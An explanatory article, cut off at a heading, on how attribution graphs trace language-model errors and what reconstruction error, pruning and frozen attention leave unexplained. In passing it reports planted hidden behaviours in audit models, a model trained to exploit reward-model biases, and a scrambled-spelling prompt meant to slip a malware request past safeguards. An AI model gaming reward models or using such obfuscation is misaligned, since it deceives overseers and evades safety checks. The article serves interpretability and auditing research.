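# Unexplained residue in attribution graphs of model errors

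## How an attribution graph traces a wrong answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to produce a particular output. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what neural networks compute in terms people can follow. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Researchers draw these graphs for both right and wrong outputs, and when an output is wrong, they hope to see where the computation went astray. But the graph always leaves out part of the computation, called the residue, which limits what anyone can conclude about the cause of the error.

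In a simple example from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models the words "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded what came next. The right continuation is "an", because the next word is "accountant". The largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, mostly got such prompts right, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time.

### Tokens, layers and features

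A language model splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words, and punctuation marks) and produces new text one token at a time. Each token position has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer of the model reads from this list and adds its own result to it. Attention layers carry information between positions, so the position of "is" can receive what earlier layers computed about "financial records". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position and pass its numbers through many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token. For the accountant sentence, the logit difference is the logit of "a" minus the logit of "an", which is positive when the wrong article has the higher logit.

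Attribution graphs use features, which are learned directions in the model's activations, instead of neurons. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A feature is active on few inputs and often stands for a concept that a person can recognise, such as accountancy or the state of Texas. Ameisen and colleagues say that a graph of raw neurons can still be informative, but features did clearly better on their measures of interpretability.

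The features come from a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the output of one MLP layer from that layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) first used transcoders to trace circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that together produce a behaviour. An encoder matrix multiplies the layer's input, a threshold function sets most of the results to zero, and a decoder matrix turns the rest into an estimate of the layer's output. Each slot between encoder and decoder is one feature, and the Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. The transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output closely while keeping the number of active features small. The estimate is never perfect, and the difference between it and the real output is called the reconstruction error.

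Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the estimated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version combined them into features at the first layer. But if the original model builds up its representation of Copenhagen over several layers, the shorter graph doesn't show that.

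A researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. The label is an interpretation, and usually a coarse one.

### Building the graph

The researcher first runs the prompt through the original model and records its activations, attention patterns and output, then builds a replacement model by substituting transcoder features for the MLP layers. When run on its own, the replacement model does not reliably reproduce the original's output. Ameisen and colleagues tested this for an 18-layer research model, using only prompts where that model predicted the next token correctly. Even with the largest transcoder they trained, the replacement model's prediction matched the original's on only about half of these prompts.

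Two repairs make the replacement usable for a given prompt. The first deals with the parts of the model that are not linear, whose output does not simply scale and add with their input. An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then moves information according to those weights. The researcher freezes these weights, called the attention pattern, at their values from the original run, but still lets the head move information. The researcher also holds constant the scaling factors in normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream. The second repair adds the reconstruction error back at every layer and position. The result is the local replacement model, whose output matches the original exactly, including the wrong article.

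This match holds by construction and only for this prompt, because the frozen patterns and added reconstruction errors are specific to it. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation agrees with the curve at that point but can diverge from it further away. The local replacement model may reach the wrong answer by a different route from the original's. Separate tests are needed to determine whether it responds to disturbances as the original does, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness.

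The graph itself has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the output logits, and error nodes, each of which stands for the reconstruction error at one layer and position. An edge runs from a source node s to a later target node t and gives the direct effect of s on t:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the linear weight from the source to the target. It sums every direct route from the source's output to the target's input, both along the residual stream and through attention heads with frozen patterns. It excludes routes through other features because they appear in the graph as separate edges. Tokens and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so their edges use the whole vector they contribute.

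Because everything between the nodes is now linear, the edges add up. If h(t) is a feature's input before its threshold, then, leaving aside any constant bias term,

h(t) = Σ A(s→t), summed over all earlier nodes s.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the accountant sentence a feature that promotes "a" receives +1.5 from a feature for job titles (activation 3, weight 0.5), +0.6 from the token "is", −0.4 from a feature for accountants and +1.3 from an error node. The sum is 3.0. If the threshold is 2, the feature is active and pushes the model towards the wrong article. Without the error node, the sum would be 1.7 and the feature would be inactive. The sum accounts for all of the feature's input, but the error node that pushed it over the threshold has no readable content and no inputs of its own to trace further back.

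The decomposition applies to the sum before the threshold because this sum splits exactly into its sources and stays informative even when it is below the threshold and the feature is inactive, as *DifFRACT* (2026) points out in extending the method to image-generating diffusion models. The split is exact partly because the graph includes error nodes. In the earlier algorithm of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, a node's attribution equals the total of its incoming edges only if the transcoders copy the MLPs perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues dropped that assumption and added error nodes for the difference between the MLPs' output and the transcoders' output.

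Software builds the graph backwards from the output. For each target node, one backward pass (the kind of calculation used to compute gradients in training) gives all the incoming edges. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released an open-source implementation, *circuit-tracer*, and its PyPI page lists ready-made transcoders for open models of up to 27 billion parameters. By default, the program traces back from the most probable next tokens. It can also trace back from the difference between two logits, which suits wrong answers well because influences that raise both "a" and "an" equally cancel out, leaving those that affected the model's preference for "a".

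A graph explains one token, or one such contrast, at a time. That is enough when the error is a single word, such as an article or a one-word reply. When a false claim is spread over a paragraph, the researcher has to decide which token it began at. Hanna and Ameisen note that some behaviours, such as the pursuit of a hidden goal, may have no single token that reveals them. They suggest tracing back from a direction in activation space that represents the whole behaviour, though few studies have tried this.

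The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, typically cutting the number of nodes to about a tenth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researcher groups those with related meanings and similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. For example, three features that respond to the word "digital" become one supernode if all that matters on the prompt is that the word starts with a D. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that worked well enough.

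The finished graph of the 14-billion-parameter model for the accountant sentence is short. Features for accountants activate features that promote the word "accountant", and these activate features that promote "an". Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes fail on such items, and Hanna and Ameisen found that far fewer features for the upcoming word are active when they do. The smaller models seem to write the wrong article, "a", because they have not yet represented the word that would require "an".

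### What drops out on the way

Attribution graphs leave out or fail to explain parts of the model's computation in several ways. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Pruning removes nodes and edges that each had little measured influence, but the output depended on them too. Attention patterns are frozen, so the graph doesn't explain why the model moved information from one position and not from another. Features that were inactive on the prompt are missing by default, even when their inactivity determined the output. The person who selects and groups nodes for the final diagram also uses judgement to leave some out.

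The explanation of the wrong article already has this difficulty because it relies on features being absent. In a companion task, where models had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming number more often when it was small. They could not tell whether the models lack such features for higher numbers or whether the transcoders had failed to learn them. Either could also be true of the missing accountant features. When Hanna and Ameisen increased the activations of the few that were present fivefold, the models became much more likely to write "an", so these features do affect the choice of article. But this does not show that their scarcity was the whole cause of the original wrong answers.

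### Planted flaws and natural failures

How much harm the residue does depends on where the failure came from. Some flaws are planted, meaning that researchers trained them into a model on purpose. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a tendency to make up citations. An AI agent investigates a model and makes ten final guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a separate model checks whether any of them matches the behaviour on record. Because that behaviour is known, researchers can still trust an explanation that covers only part of the computation if that part agrees with it.

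Lindsey and colleagues traced an answer from a model whose training was documented. Others at Anthropic had trained it to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to documents in its training data, reward models like chocolate in recipes, and further training had taught the model to act accordingly. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The graph contained features for reward-model biases, but they contributed only weakly. Ordinary cooking features, such as one for herbs, contributed more. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that training had given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate, in addition to its more general goal of pleasing reward models. That conclusion relies on knowing how the model was trained. Without the training record, an edge from herbs to chocolate would only look odd, and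 a researcher might have accepted reward-model biases as the explanation. Even with the record, the check is coarse, because the record describes what training taught the model but not which internal parts carry it.

A natural failure arises from ordinary training, and nobody knows its cause in advance. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Nobody had planted this made-up citation. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for familiar names were active and suppressed features that normally lead the model to say it cannot answer. When the team strongly inhibited the familiar-name features, the model eventually declined to name a paper. The account is plausible and the experiment supports it. But if something in the error nodes or the attention patterns also drove the answer, researchers could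 not find the omission by comparing the graph with a known cause, as they can with a planted flaw. The graph of a natural failure can look just as convincing when the cause may lie in the untraced part.

An explanation of a natural failure can also be tested by whether it predicts what happens when the prompt changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this test because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. In its example of a coding mistake, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. The names clearly matter, but this result doesn't show what happens inside the model between the names and the wrong range, which is why Karvonen and colleagues restrict their explanations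 to behaviour. Two graphs with quite different internal routes could both predict that renaming helps.

Success with planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. In the same study, three tools that read a model's activations did not improve predictions about natural behaviours, though they had helped investigators in earlier work on planted ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves conspicuous traces, such as an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas a natural failure usually depends on something ordinary in the prompt, which the tools seldom link to the behaviour. They did not test attribution graphs, which do draw such links, but they mention access to a model's circuits as one possible remedy. The value of a graph for explaining a natural failure would depend on whether it can trace the decisive link.

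## Reconstruction loss and error nodes

A decisive link can go missing in the reconstruction error, also called the reconstruction loss, which the graph represents with error nodes.

### What an error node holds

For layer ℓ and token position p, let y(ℓ,p) be the vector that the model's MLP really outputs and ŷ(ℓ,p) the transcoder's estimate of it. The error node at that layer and position stands for the difference:

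e(ℓ,p) = y(ℓ,p) − ŷ(ℓ,p)

The 18-layer research model of Ameisen and colleagues has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a 20-token prompt comes with 340 error nodes.

Adding the loss back makes the local replacement model exact, because ŷ + e = y. This holds however bad the transcoder is. If a transcoder output zero for every input, the loss would equal the MLP's whole output. The local replacement model would still give the original model's answer, but the graph would consist of tokens, error nodes and logits, with no features. So when a local replacement model reproduces a wrong answer, this is not evidence that its features explain the answer.

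The researcher obtains e by subtraction after running the original model, then treats it as a constant, so error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In the original model, the missing part of the MLP's output did depend on earlier layers, but the graph doesn't show how. Even on the prompt being traced, the constant goes out of date if the researcher changes something upstream. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reproduced the effect of such changes almost perfectly using exact feature values and the loss from after the change, but not using the same values and the loss from before it.

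A small loss can have a large effect on a later feature. Suppose an MLP outputs (2.0, −1.0) and the transcoder estimates (1.7, −0.4), leaving a loss of (0.3, −0.6). Measured by squared length, the loss is 9% of the output. A later feature that reads along the direction (1, −0.5) receives 2.5 from this output, and 0.6 of that, or 24%, comes from the loss. Another feature that reads along (2, 1) receives 3.0, but the loss adds nothing because its two parts cancel. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues use the replacement and completeness scores, which track influence through the graph, in addition to the size of the loss.

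### How large the loss is

In training, Ameisen and colleagues minimise the squared loss, summed over layers, plus a penalty that grows as more features become active:

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

A smaller λ would allow more active features and reduce the loss, but the graphs would have more nodes to read. The team aimed for active features per token in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this gave interpretable graphs.

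Researchers usually normalise the loss relative to the real output. *DifFRACT*, for example, divides the average squared loss by the variance of the MLP's output, so 100% means the transcoder does no better than always predicting the average output. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalised loss of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features, with 235 active per token, still left a loss of 21.7%. Haiku made up the Karpathy citation, so the best-known graph of a natural failure comes from the model with the larger loss.

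Adding features reduces the loss but takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The transcoder's design also affects the loss. In the image models that *DifFRACT* studies, transcoders for the text stream had twice the loss, or needed several times as many active features, if they did not receive the current image-generation step as an extra input. Part of any loss therefore comes from the transcoder rather than the model it imitates.

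All these percentages are averages, and the result for a single prompt can be much worse. They also measure each layer separately. The next-token comparison mentioned earlier, which doesn't add the loss back, is a more demanding test. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reached 50% agreement on it. Ameisen and colleagues describe the test as hard because one bad estimate can spoil the result. The model also computes attention as usual during the test, so a bad estimate can change which positions later layers attend to.

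Because that test covered only correct predictions, the 50% figure does not directly measure agreement on wrong ones. Ameisen and colleagues also excluded trivial cases by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted with a probability below 80%. Agreement on wrong answers could be lower, for instance if the model's top choices are often nearly tied when it is wrong, so that a small reconstruction error changes the answer. It could also be higher if many wrong answers come from simple patterns that a transcoder learns easily.

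Newer figures look much better. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied language models that store facts about a user and retrieve them later. Such a system has to extract facts from a conversation (Write), decide whether to add, update or delete a stored fact (Manage), and answer questions from what it has stored (Read). On prompts for these three tasks, replacement models for Qwen-3 models agreed with the originals on at least 97.3% of next tokens. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

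| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 18-layer research model | Qwen-3 with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters |
| Transcoder | cross-layer, 10 million features in total | one per layer, 163,840 features each |
| Prompts | varied text of the kind used in pretraining | 50 templated prompts for each of three tasks |
| Token to predict | any word that the model gets right with under 80% confidence | first content word after a fixed opening |
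| Same next token | 50% | 98.7% (0.6B and 14B), 97.3% (4B and 8B) |

The template probably explains much of the gap. In the Manage task, the prompt calls for one of four words, and in the Write task the answer has to continue a sentence that begins with "User". Both allow far fewer plausible continuations than the middle of a random web page. Mao and colleagues do not specify whether their replacement models had frozen attention or the loss added back. With both, agreement should be complete apart from rounding, so the loss was probably left out, but frozen attention alone would make the test easier. On 150 prompts, 98.7% and 97.3% agreement amount to two and four mismatches, so the differences between the four models mean little.

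In the smallest model, Mao and colleagues found no sign of features that extract or retrieve facts, and they take the 98.7% agreement to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason. That conclusion seems too strong, because a replacement model could often get the first word after "User" right without representing the fact that follows. They also traced circuits only for correct outputs, so their study, like the older one, does not measure how well a replacement model reproduces the original's wrong answers.

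### Why a wrong answer might leave more loss

There are several reasons to expect more reconstruction loss when a model answers wrongly than when it answers correctly, but the evidence for them is uneven. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) already includes the influence of error nodes among the statistics it uses to predict wrong reasoning steps.

Unusual inputs are the most obvious source of reconstruction error. A transcoder learns from a large sample of text and is likely to do worst on prompts that don't resemble it. Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malicious software, with scrambled spelling and capital letters meant to get the request past the model's safeguards. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error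 nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Perhaps the model had worked out what the request was, or perhaps the strange spelling was enough to trigger a refusal. If the spelling was enough, the model would probably also refuse a harmless request scrambled in the same way, but the graph doesn't show which explanation is right.

This case shows that error nodes can completely hide the origin of an output. It does not show that failures leave more reconstruction loss, because the refusal was the right response. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the large loss to the oddness of the prompt, which is plausible but based here on a single example.

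Sparse autoencoders provide broader evidence. They are closely related to transcoders, but they reconstruct a model's activations at one point from those same activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) compared autoencoders of different sizes and found that the larger ones mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as the smaller ones did. Some contexts are therefore consistently hard to reconstruct, and a moderately larger dictionary of features won't change which ones. The paper did not check whether models also answer wrongly more often in these contexts.

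Rare concepts may be another source of loss. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their transcoders are too small to have a feature for everything the model knows. According to Engels and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues found that the frequency of a concept predicts whether a sparse autoencoder learns it, based on groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An answer that depends on an obscure town is therefore more likely to pass through an error node than one that depends on Paris. Models presumably also make more mistakes about obscure towns, but a link between those mistakes and error nodes is conjecture. As with the accountant features, a missing feature for the town could also mean that the model never represented the town. In that case, the lack of a representation would cause the wrong answer, and the missing feature would not be a gap in the explanation.

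Losses can also build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues observed this in replacement models without the correction, where each layer's transcoder receives input that earlier losses have already distorted. Because the transcoder was trained only on the original model's undistorted activations, its own estimate gets worse too. Adding the loss back prevents this for the prompt being traced. Tracing a cause through many steps has a similar problem, because at each step some of the influence may come from an error node, which can't be traced further. If that share were 10% at every step (an invented figure), a researcher could trace 81% of the influence back through two steps but only 48% through seven, the length of the Copenhagen path in the ordinary transcoders. One missing feature can break such a path altogether, which Ameisen and colleagues give as a reason for preferring cross-layer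 transcoders, which have shorter paths. The build-up of losses does not show whether wrong answers involve longer paths than right ones.

### What the loss contains

Engels and colleagues found that the loss has a good deal of structure. This matters because the effects of random noise would be unlikely to add up to a cause of anything. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Then they fitted a linear function to predict the autoencoder's loss from its input activation, and tested it on held-out activations. Depending on the autoencoder, the function accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the loss, and 15% to 72% of the variation in the full loss vector, which includes its direction.

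Shrinkage explains at most part of the predicted loss. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the real activations, but a loss that came only from this would point in the same direction as the activation. The predicted loss had a cosine similarity of only around 0.5 with the activation, where 1 would mean identical directions. Engels and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn large regions of the activation space. The predictable part of the loss probably includes concepts for which the autoencoder has no feature yet.

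The rest of the loss, which no linear function of the activation predicts, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the autoencoders grew but the number of active features stayed the same. In some other layers it fell slightly. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the loss, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. The differences are modest, but they fit the idea that some of the loss does not consist of missing features and that larger dictionaries would not remove it.

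Theory gives some reason to expect this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reviews simplified models in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others active at the same time. A threshold can suppress these traces, but it also shrinks the values of the features that are active. Some loss could therefore remain even if the dictionary contained every feature. In one example, two features share a single dimension. A purely linear readout always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout with a threshold leaves less as the features become rarer. Real models may also store information in other ways, so these examples show that such loss is possible, but not how much of it a particular transcoder has.

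A more direct way to find out whether the loss matters is to remove the error nodes. Marks and colleagues did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), using circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream did far more damage than removing those at the outputs of attention and MLP layers. This makes sense, because the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, whereas an MLP's output is only one layer's addition to it. The error nodes in an attribution graph are of the less damaging kind, since transcoders replace only MLP outputs.

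A drop in performance after removal is hard to interpret, though. The loss may have carried information the model needed, or the reconstruction alone may be so unlike normal activations that later layers handle it badly. Engels and colleagues recount a debate about this. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction harmed a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size, which suggested that the loss was unusually harmful. Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, repeated the comparison with a more realistic random change, taken from the difference between two real activations, and the effect disappeared. So the loss does about as much harm as other changes of that size in directions the model uses, which is still more than noise would do.

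Engels and colleagues also restored the predictable and unpredictable parts of the loss one at a time. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, which is evidence against dismissing the unpredictable part as an artefact of the autoencoder. The results do not show what either part means. They are also averages over ordinary text, so they do not show that the part responsible for a particular wrong answer is large.

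Some of the loss may be traceable. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of the loss in one layer of Gemma 2 9B from the features of the preceding layer and of its attention and MLP outputs. An attribution graph could in principle give its error nodes incoming edges for this share, but the rest of the loss would still have no traceable source.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to transcoders. *DifFRACT* trained autoencoders and transcoders of the same design on the same image model and found that transcoders did as well or slightly better at a given number of active features. The losses may therefore be similar in size, but the comparison did not examine their content. A transcoder's loss could also include computations inside the MLP that it never learned to imitate, which an autoencoder's loss cannot include because an autoencoder only copies activations.

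### Tracing through the model's own neurons

Researchers can avoid reconstruction loss by tracing circuits through a model's original neurons instead of a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They dispute the common view that such circuits need too many neurons to be useful. They argue that earlier comparisons used an MLP layer's outputs, which mix its neurons together. Using the neurons' activations instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. A newer attribution method, which needs one backward pass rather than an average over many, closed most of the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders.

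In the main test by Arora and colleagues, the model has to choose the verb that agrees with the subject, for example by preferring "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs, replacing the activity of all other neurons with its average. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and averaging out those 200 removed nearly all of it. The autoencoder circuits in the comparison did no better, although they could include error nodes that had enough influence.

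The finding seems to conflict with that of Ameisen and colleagues, whose graphs of raw neurons did clearly worse than graphs of features. But they set all neurons below a certain activation to zero, which discards part of the computation and creates its own loss. Arora and colleagues note that Ameisen and colleagues did not report a version that simply replaces the features with all the neurons. However, the grammatical test is narrow, and 200 neurons that preserve the choice of a verb may not be as easy to understand as 200 features.

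The main drawback is that the graphs are hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the name of a capital. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's answer, so these neurons do play a part, but the other 234 also had influence and are missing from the final diagram. There are even more edges than neurons. In the grammatical test, it took about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the preference.

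*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling to reduce the manual work. The program records which input tokens drive each neuron and which output tokens it promotes, then groups neurons that are alike in both respects. A language model writes a description of each group, and another model predicts the group's behaviour from the description alone. On the capitals task, predictions from these descriptions correlated with the groups' real responses to input about as well as predictions from human descriptions did (0.77 against 0.78), and correlated better with the groups' effects on the output (0.81 against 0.65). A researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

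Neuron tracing therefore avoids error nodes but makes the graph harder to interpret. This tradeoff can be worthwhile when studying a wrong answer, because a researcher can trace the inputs of a neuron even if its meaning is unclear, while an error node has no inputs to trace. The explanation is still incomplete, because the method keeps only neurons whose influence exceeds a threshold and holds attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt, as transcoder graphs do.

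## Pruned nodes, frozen attention and inactive features

The graph would have gaps even if the transcoder had no reconstruction loss, because of pruning, frozen attention patterns, inactive features and the researcher's selection of nodes.

### How pruning works

Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph by estimating how much each node influences the output along every path, direct or indirect. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that each node's inputs sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of these normalised weights along it. If A is the matrix of normalised weights and I the identity matrix, then

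B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the summed strength of all paths between any two nodes. A node's influence is the strength of its paths to the output tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps those at the top that together hold about 80% of the total. It then multiplies each remaining edge's normalised weight by the influence of the edge's target, and keeps the edges that hold about 98% of the resulting score.

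In a small graph with invented numbers, the output "a" receives +3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y. X receives +2 from the token "is" and +2 from an error node, while Y gets all its input from the token "records". X has an influence of 0.75, "is" and the error node have 0.375 each, and Y and "records" have 0.25 each. These add up to 2.0 rather than 1 because a path counts once for every node on it. X, "is" and the error node make up 75% of the total, and adding either of the others would exceed 80%, so the program drops "records" and Y, the only feature that pushed against the wrong article.

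Keeping 80% of the influence is therefore not the same as explaining 80% of the logit. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds correspond only very roughly to a share of the influence on the output. They call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve important paths while making graphs small enough to read. These settings typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, depending on prompt length. Hanna and Ameisen used the same values for their Qwen-3 graphs, and the package page for Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* software lists them as defaults.

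Ameisen and colleagues also pruned one graph, for a prompt that called for an acronym, at four node thresholds. The completeness score is roughly the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, and here pruned nodes lower it just as error nodes do.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
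| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to the default lowers completeness by 17 percentage points. Pruning must account for the whole drop, since the transcoder stayed the same. A researcher would have to read more than four times as many nodes to recover those points.

### Error nodes that disappear

Pruning can probably remove error nodes as well. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published ranks all nodes together and exempts none. It must be incomplete, because it would also drop the output nodes, which have no outgoing edges and therefore no influence. But later studies also suggest that pruning can remove error nodes. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether model-written code is correct, prunes each graph at the 80% threshold and then counts the remaining error nodes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* also uses such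 a count. If pruning never removed an error node, the count would depend only on the number of layers and tokens.

A pruned graph with few visible error nodes may still have a large reconstruction loss, spread over many error nodes that were each too weak to survive pruning. *DifFRACT* exempts error nodes from pruning because otherwise, when the visible inputs to a feature did not fully account for it, a researcher could not tell whether pruning had removed error nodes or the graph lacked some real structure.

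*DifFRACT* also marks a gap that arises before pruning, because the program stops after 1,000 backward passes per graph. It puts the features whose inputs it never traced in separate "truncation-error" nodes, so researchers can see whether a gap comes from the transcoder or from the limited budget. In a test on 30 target features, increasing the budget from 500 to 1,500 passes raised the correlation between the graph's predictions and the effects of real ablations only from 0.66 to 0.69, but doubled the size of the pruned graph.

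The *circuit-tracer* software has a comparable limit, 7,500 feature nodes by default. At about 100 active features per token, a 75-token prompt would reach it. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues, too, can build the graph outwards from its most influential nodes instead of tracing everything first.

### Many weak contributions

Pruning removes nodes that each have little influence, but together these nodes can determine the output when the logit difference is small. Suppose that in the accountant sentence the logit difference is +0.2, so the model narrowly prefers the wrong article, "a". The strongest nodes contribute +3.7 and −4.3, for a net −0.6, which favours "an". Another 100 nodes contribute 0.02 each, 70 of them towards "a" and 30 towards "an", for a net +0.8. Ignoring signs, the strongest nodes account for 8.0 of the total 10.0, exactly 80%, so pruning keeps them and removes the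 other 100. The remaining nodes favour the right article, although the model's output was the wrong one. Testing the weak nodes one at a time would not reveal the cause, because removing any one of them leaves "a" ahead.

If all contributions act directly on the logit difference, the dropped nodes in this example can shift it by at most 2.0. If "a" had led by 5, the strong nodes alone would still have put it ahead. With a lead of 0.2, they might not have. There is no equally simple bound for a graph with several steps between prompt and output.

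Measurements from *DifFRACT* show that very small contributions add up in practice. The program ignores contributions below 0.001 when it builds a graph. For 51 features in the image stream, the sum of the visible inputs missed the true value by a median of 3.1, compared with a typical true value of about 50. To produce such a gap, thousands of tiny contributions must have had the same sign. The gap averaged 7.9% of the true value before pruning and 12.4% afterwards, and reached 31% for one feature. These figures may understate what is missing, because omitted positive and negative contributions cancel in the sum.

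Tracing back from the most probable tokens can increase the risk of pruning a node that affected the model's choice. A node that raises the logits of "a" and "an" equally doesn't affect the choice between them, but it gets a high influence score and can displace a weaker node that does. Starting from the difference between the two logits prevents this, but the researcher has to know which two tokens to compare.

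Transcoder features are often narrower than the concepts researchers care about, which may cause further losses. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become narrower as the transcoder grew. If several narrow features together represent one broad concept, each has less influence and is more likely to fall below the pruning threshold. A larger transcoder could thus reduce the reconstruction loss but increase the loss from pruning, though nobody seems to have measured this tradeoff.

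Attribution patching, a related method, uses gradients to estimate how much each component of a model affects the output. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), it discards cooperating attention heads when the circuit has to be very small. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the discarded heads help it avoid repeating "John". Attribution graphs also rank components by individual scores, but they calculate influence differently, so this finding does not show that they lose the same heads.

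### Frozen attention

Frozen attention patterns can hide the most important step in a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continued with "Sally". The graph correctly shows features on the first "Sally" connecting directly to the output, but this explains little. Earlier work on small models had found induction heads, which are attention heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Such a head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, and the graph omits this reason.

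The same problem occurs in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B, and the graph traced this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph does not show how the model picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues then found by hand three features that seem to be active on correct options. Interventions confirmed that these features are crucial, but the graph had not led the researchers to them.

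If the model had answered C, the graph would probably have looked much the same, with a path from the letter C to the output. The model's mistake would have been attending to the wrong option, and the graph doesn't explain that choice because it holds attention fixed.

Frozen attention also affects pruning. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly by changing attention patterns. The graph has no edges for such effects, so pruning is likely to remove a node that acts only through them, even if the node is important.

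Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs essentially useless. They focused on cases where attention patterns were not the interesting part of the computation. Their published examples are therefore a biased sample for estimating how often a graph contains the decisive step.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

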